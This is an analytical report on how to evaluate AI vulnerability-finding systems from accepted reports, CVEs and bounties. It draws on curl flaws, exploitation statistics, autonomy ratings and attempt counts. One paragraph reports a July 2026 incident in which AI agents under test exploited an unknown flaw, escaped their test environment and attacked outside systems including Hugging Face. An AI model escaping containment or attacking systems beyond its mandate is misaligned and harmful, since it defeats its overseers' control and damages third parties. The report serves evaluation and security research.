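Evaluators can also learn about missed flaws by planting vulnerabilities in a private copy of the code and counting how many the AI system finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions this as a way to measure human testers. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result is more useful for comparing AI systems than for estimating how many flaws remain.

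If three experts each spend two hours on each of the 150 sampled reports, the audit takes 900 hours, not counting any planted cases. Evaluators can reduce that work by combining a smaller expert sample with the maintainers' verdicts on everything else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes this method for automated judges. Suppose experts call 24% of a random sample real, and maintainers had accepted 18% of that sample but only 15% of all reports. The sample probably contains slightly too many real reports, so the evaluator lowers the 24% by some fraction of the three-point difference, choosing the fraction that makes the estimate most precise.

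## What acceptance proves about a finding and about the AI system

Even a perfect audit would establish only how many of an AI system's reports describe real vulnerabilities. Someone may already have known about a real flaw, an attacker may be unable to use it, or it may not be severe. The AI system may also have had help finding it, or may be unable to find another like it. People often overlook these possibilities when a report is accepted.

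### Six claims about an accepted report

| Claim | Maintainer accepts the report | CVE record | Bounty payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Strong evidence | Strong if the software's maker assigned it, weaker if a third party did | Strong evidence |
| It was new | New to the maintainers | New to the catalogue, as far as the CNA knew | New to the sponsor |
| An attacker can use it | Possible, in the maintainers' judgement | Weak evidence | Strong if the sponsor required a working exploit |
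| It is severe | Only if the maintainers also rated it highly | No evidence without a score that somebody checked | A large payment is fair evidence |
| The AI system found it without help | No evidence | Very little, even if the credits name an AI system | No evidence |
| The AI system could do it again | Very little | Very little | Very little |

The evidence is strongest for the first claim. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* reports that before accepting a report, curl's maintainers run its reproducer, question the reporter and write a first patch, which also helps them check that they understand the flaw. A third party may assign a CVE without doing any of this, as happened with the invented SQLite flaws.

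A flaw that is new to the maintainers may already be known to attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, there was evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE record was published.

The verdicts provide little evidence for the last two claims because the people judging a report don't need to know where it came from. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg writes that it rarely matters to a security team whether somebody found a flaw by accident, by reading every line of the code or with an AI system. The team wants to know whether the problem is real and how much harm it could do.

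### The curl flaw CVE-2026-92392

The most serious curl flaw of 2026 so far is a good test of the table. curl keeps a record in memory of each transfer it is making. After certain failed uploads, it released that memory but kept its address, and could later use whatever was there. In the right circumstances, a malicious server could have put its own data there by then.

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw on 15 September and demonstrated that a server could use it to run code on the computer uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed the report within hours (Stenberg, 2026, *A UAF turned RCE*). They rated the flaw HIGH and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix to users sooner. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), it was curl's first HIGH flaw since October 2023, and every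 release since February 2025 had contained it.

Still, the maintainers expect that a real attack would probably just crash curl. The victim would have to upload a file to the attacker's server, which would need a valid certificate. The attacker would also have to know how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory, which varies by operating system and by the application using curl. The maintainers therefore rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL. In the 16 October issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that running code this way takes "a long series of bad luck".

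Readers can confirm the first claim in the table without trusting the maintainers, because the report is public and includes a packaged test environment that reproduces the attack. The flaw was new to the maintainers. An attacker can use it in principle, and Tong's demonstration is much better evidence of that than the acceptance alone. The flaw is severe by curl's standards, although the demonstration could make the danger to a typical user seem greater than it is.

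The CVE record adds almost no evidence beyond the maintainers' acceptance, because curl's maintainers assign their own CVE identifiers and the two aren't independent confirmations. curl no longer offers bounties, so an evaluator who scored Anthropic's system by payments would have given it no credit for finding the worst curl flaw in three years.

Neither the acceptance nor the CVE shows how much of the work an AI system did. Stenberg, the lead developer of the affected software, writes that Tong found the flaw using OSS Scanner and adds that this "presumably" involves Anthropic's AI models.

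### Two milder flaws of the same kind

An evaluator can infer little about severity from the kind of error without also knowing what has to happen before the error occurs. CVE-2026-92392 is a use-after-free, which reports often present as dangerous in itself. In September 2026, curl published another use-after-free in its HTTP/2 code and rated it LOW. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) explains that an application must first switch on two optional features, then receive and accept a file it didn't ask for.

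AISLE found a third use-after-free in the HTTP/2 code. An application can trigger it only by using a particular option, which curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) calls one of the "extremely rarely used options". OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still gives the flaw a critical CVSS score of 9.8. The same entry shows that Ubuntu, a Linux distribution that includes curl, rates the flaw low.

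An evaluator could credit AISLE's system with a critical flaw or a minor one, depending on which line of the entry they copied. The low rating seems more accurate, because hardly any application uses the option. The evaluator needs the reasoning behind a rating as well as the number, as with bounty reports, where one flaw could receive five different scores.

### How many published flaws attackers use

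Only about one published vulnerability in a hundred has known attacks. The 495 flaws on Garrity's list equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because CVE records have increased faster than known attacks. In the latest half-year, the number of CVEs grew by 45% and the number of newly listed exploited flaws by 10%.

Many of the 495 flaws had been public for months or years, so the 1.4% isn't strictly the share of new flaws that attackers use. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, roughly 200 had known attacks within 31 days, which is about 0.6%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 new CVEs and 674 newly listed exploited flaws for the first eight months of the year. It deliberately doesn't divide one number by the other. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases the number of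 new CVEs even if attackers do nothing new.

A high severity score is a poor guide to whether attackers have exploited a flaw. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, compared 400,837 public vulnerabilities with a list of those confirmed as exploited. The list included 1.2% of the flaws that scored at least 9.0 (626 of 54,012) and 0.3% of the rest, so critical flaws were nearly four times as likely to have known attacks. But 188 of the 1,733 exploited flaws scored below 7.0, and a company that patched only flaws rated 7.0 or higher would have missed them. Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise over time, so some of the exploited flaws may have looked less serious when they were first published. CISA, for instance, raised its score for the Screen Sharing flaw that attackers had used on Macs.

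*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also found that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of CVEs. The remaining 99% aren't necessarily harmless, though. An attack becomes known only if somebody notices and reports it, so an attack on one company through an obscure program might never reach any list. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks there on 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA's official list of exploited vulnerabilities included only 12 of those 61. Websites built with content management systems such as WordPress account for a third of VulnCheck's list, partly because several security firms specialise in watching them.

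Attacks also take time to appear. For flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE record to listing was 80 days. The Hacker News reported no known attacks using CVE-2026-92392, but its article came out on the same day as the details. If none ever appear, the flaw may still have been dangerous, since attacks can be prevented when the finder tells the maintainers first and people install the fix.

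### Credit and human work

The credit for a flaw may name a person, a company or an AI system. curl's maintainers credit Tong by name. AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536* says only that AISLE discovered the flaw, so the finder could be its software, its staff or both. Many CVE records name no finder.

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about its findings, but mainly about the flaws themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists the contents of the text behind each hash in its ledger, including the project, the exact code version, the time of discovery, the severity ratings, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The list does not include the model, the hours people spent on the finding, or the cost.

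Two OSS Scanner disclosures about curl show quite different things about the system. The table compares the HIGH flaw with the 45 claims that arrived in November, based on Stenberg's accounts and Anthropic's description of the service.

| | HIGH flaw, September | 45 claims, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it | Luna Tong, using OSS Scanner | An automated email |
| Human work before submission | Not described | No human review |
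| Evidence supplied | A demonstration of code execution | A reproducer for each claim |
| Claims that weren't vulnerabilities | Not stated | 40 |
| Model used | Not stated | Not stated |

The September report is more impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of the work was the scanner's and how much was Tong's. Tong may have done little more than forward the scanner's output, or may have spent two weeks turning a suspected crash into an attack. Outsiders also don't know how many other suspected flaws Tong looked at first. The November batch contained nothing rated above LOW, but it is better evidence about the scanner because the maintainers judged all 45 claims and nobody had removed the bad ones beforehand. But Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model it uses or how often it rescans a project, so nobody else could repeat the test.

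Lbath and colleagues used published accounts to rate how independently AI systems had worked, on a scale from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on them for long periods. At A3 a person still sets up each target or helps when the system gets stuck, and at A4 the system completes the task on a given target alone. Two of the researchers rated 16 combinations of task and public access and compared their ratings with those of their AI pipeline. The two sets of ratings agreed on only ten at first, and on 15 after the researchers wrote more detailed rules. Since people who study the question full time needed detailed rules to judge how much help a system had, a credit line in an advisory isn't enough to establish it.

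A system keeps its level on this scale even if a person checks its results afterwards. Lbath and colleagues therefore place XBOW's system at A4 from June 2025, although the company's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them.

The finder's identity can still help show how much the AI contributed. When a famous researcher uses an AI system, the researcher might have done all the work behind an accepted report. If the reporter is a beginner, the AI probably did more. In the first ten months of 2026, people and organisations that had never appeared in a CVE record received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities. But some of these newcomers may be experienced researchers who had never asked for a CVE, or companies that have only just started looking for vulnerabilities.

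### One success and many attempts

An accepted report proves that the system, with whatever help it had, succeeded once. To predict whether it will succeed again, an evaluator has to know how many times it tried. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which AI systems had to turn flaws in browser engines into complete working attacks. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos succeeded in 14%.

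If every attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, a company that made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. If it published only that success, readers could not distinguish its system from one that succeeds every time. But the attempts may not be independent. A model that always succeeds on 14% of the flaws and never on the others would have the same average success rate, yet 20 attempts on one of the others would all fail. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each target as well as the total.

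Lbath and colleagues advise people who use AI systems to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. That would help, but reports have already been selected from a larger set of results. The number of runs that found nothing and the number of candidates people discarded matter just as much for estimating what the next finding will cost.

The share of reports that maintainers fix is a poor substitute for these numbers. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep, which sends a small number of selected findings, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent without an outside review. This doesn't necessarily mean Big Sleep is 19 times as accurate, because the two programmes differ in their targets and in the age and severity of their reports, and maintainers may not have reached most of Anthropic's reports. An automatic tester of the Linux kernel that predates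 the AI finders had only 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days.

### Dangerous flaws that earn no credit

Governments and AI companies also want to know whether a model could help somebody attack other people's computers. A model with a poor record of accepted reports may still be dangerous, because an attacker can use a flaw that is already known and doesn't need a CVE, a polite description or a maintainer's agreement that the flaw matters.

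Maintainer acceptance most clearly fails to measure an AI system's ability to attack known flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, Mythos could write attacks on browser engines within hours by studying fixes that the developers had already published. GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox from information that was public when each release came out. A maintainer would reject reports of these flaws as already known, but attacks on them can remain useful for a long time because many users install fixes late. By Verizon's figures, organisations in 2025 had completely dealt with only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in their systems.

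An incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence of what AI agents can do, because it didn't depend on anyone accepting a report. Agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment. Over days to weeks, they attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, independently confirmed what happened.

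Some rejected findings pose little danger. If curl's maintainers reject a bug because they can't see how it would hurt anybody, an attacker will probably also struggle to do harm with it. Duplicates are more worrying, since an attacker can use a flaw until people install the fix, no matter who reported it first. Flaws outside a bounty programme's scope may be just as useful to an attacker.

Minor flaws can also become serious in combination. At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out that attackers can chain weaknesses together and that a CVE record doesn't represent such a chain well. A maintainer who judges each report separately could reject bugs that are dangerous only together. It is unclear how often this happens with AI findings, and the possibility doesn't justify treating every rejected bug as dangerous.

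The choice of target matters more. People have examined curl's code for almost thirty years, so a system that finds nothing new there may still find many vulnerabilities in software that nobody has checked, which attackers can target instead.

### Long lists of minor flaws

Counts of accepted reports can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The curl maintainers rated 23 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in version 8.23.0 LOW and the other, CVE-2026-92392, HIGH. A system that found all the LOW flaws would have 23 times the count of one that found only the HIGH flaw, although an attacker would surely prefer the HIGH one. Companies advertise such counts. In June, AISLE (2026) announced six new CVEs in curl and described this as more than twice as many as the nearest AI security platform had found.

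Data on attacks seem to support this objection. Garrity collected 1,061 vulnerabilities that people attribute to AI systems and found known attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The ratio for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so he concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others. With only 14 cases, however, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the 1.4% includes new attacks on old flaws.

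A bigger problem with using these figures to judge danger is that they cover only flaws that somebody chose to report. They provide little evidence of what would happen if someone used the same system to find flaws and kept them secret.

AI systems find serious flaws as well as trivial ones. curl may be unusual, because people had already found many of its serious flaws. Across the CVE catalogue, Lbath and colleagues found that records crediting an AI system were rated critical or high about as often as other records from the same CNAs. The share of all CVEs with such a rating rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. These ratings have all the weaknesses of CVSS scores, but they don't suggest that AI discoveries are especially minor.

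A better reason for caution is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. An attacker must also turn it into a working exploit, deliver it to the victim and do harm without being stopped. Most accepted reports show only that a flaw exists. Public data so far show little sign that AI systems are speeding up the other steps. Among flaws that CISA lists as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. No source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers have yet to use these systems widely.

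Accepted reports therefore set a minimum for what a system can do with the help it had, but no maximum. The best finding determines that minimum, so one demonstrated takeover of a well-tested program should count for more than dozens of flaws rated LOW. A maintainer choosing a scanner has good reason to care about its average report, but a company deciding whether to release a model should care more about its best result, and should find out how much human help and how many attempts that result took.
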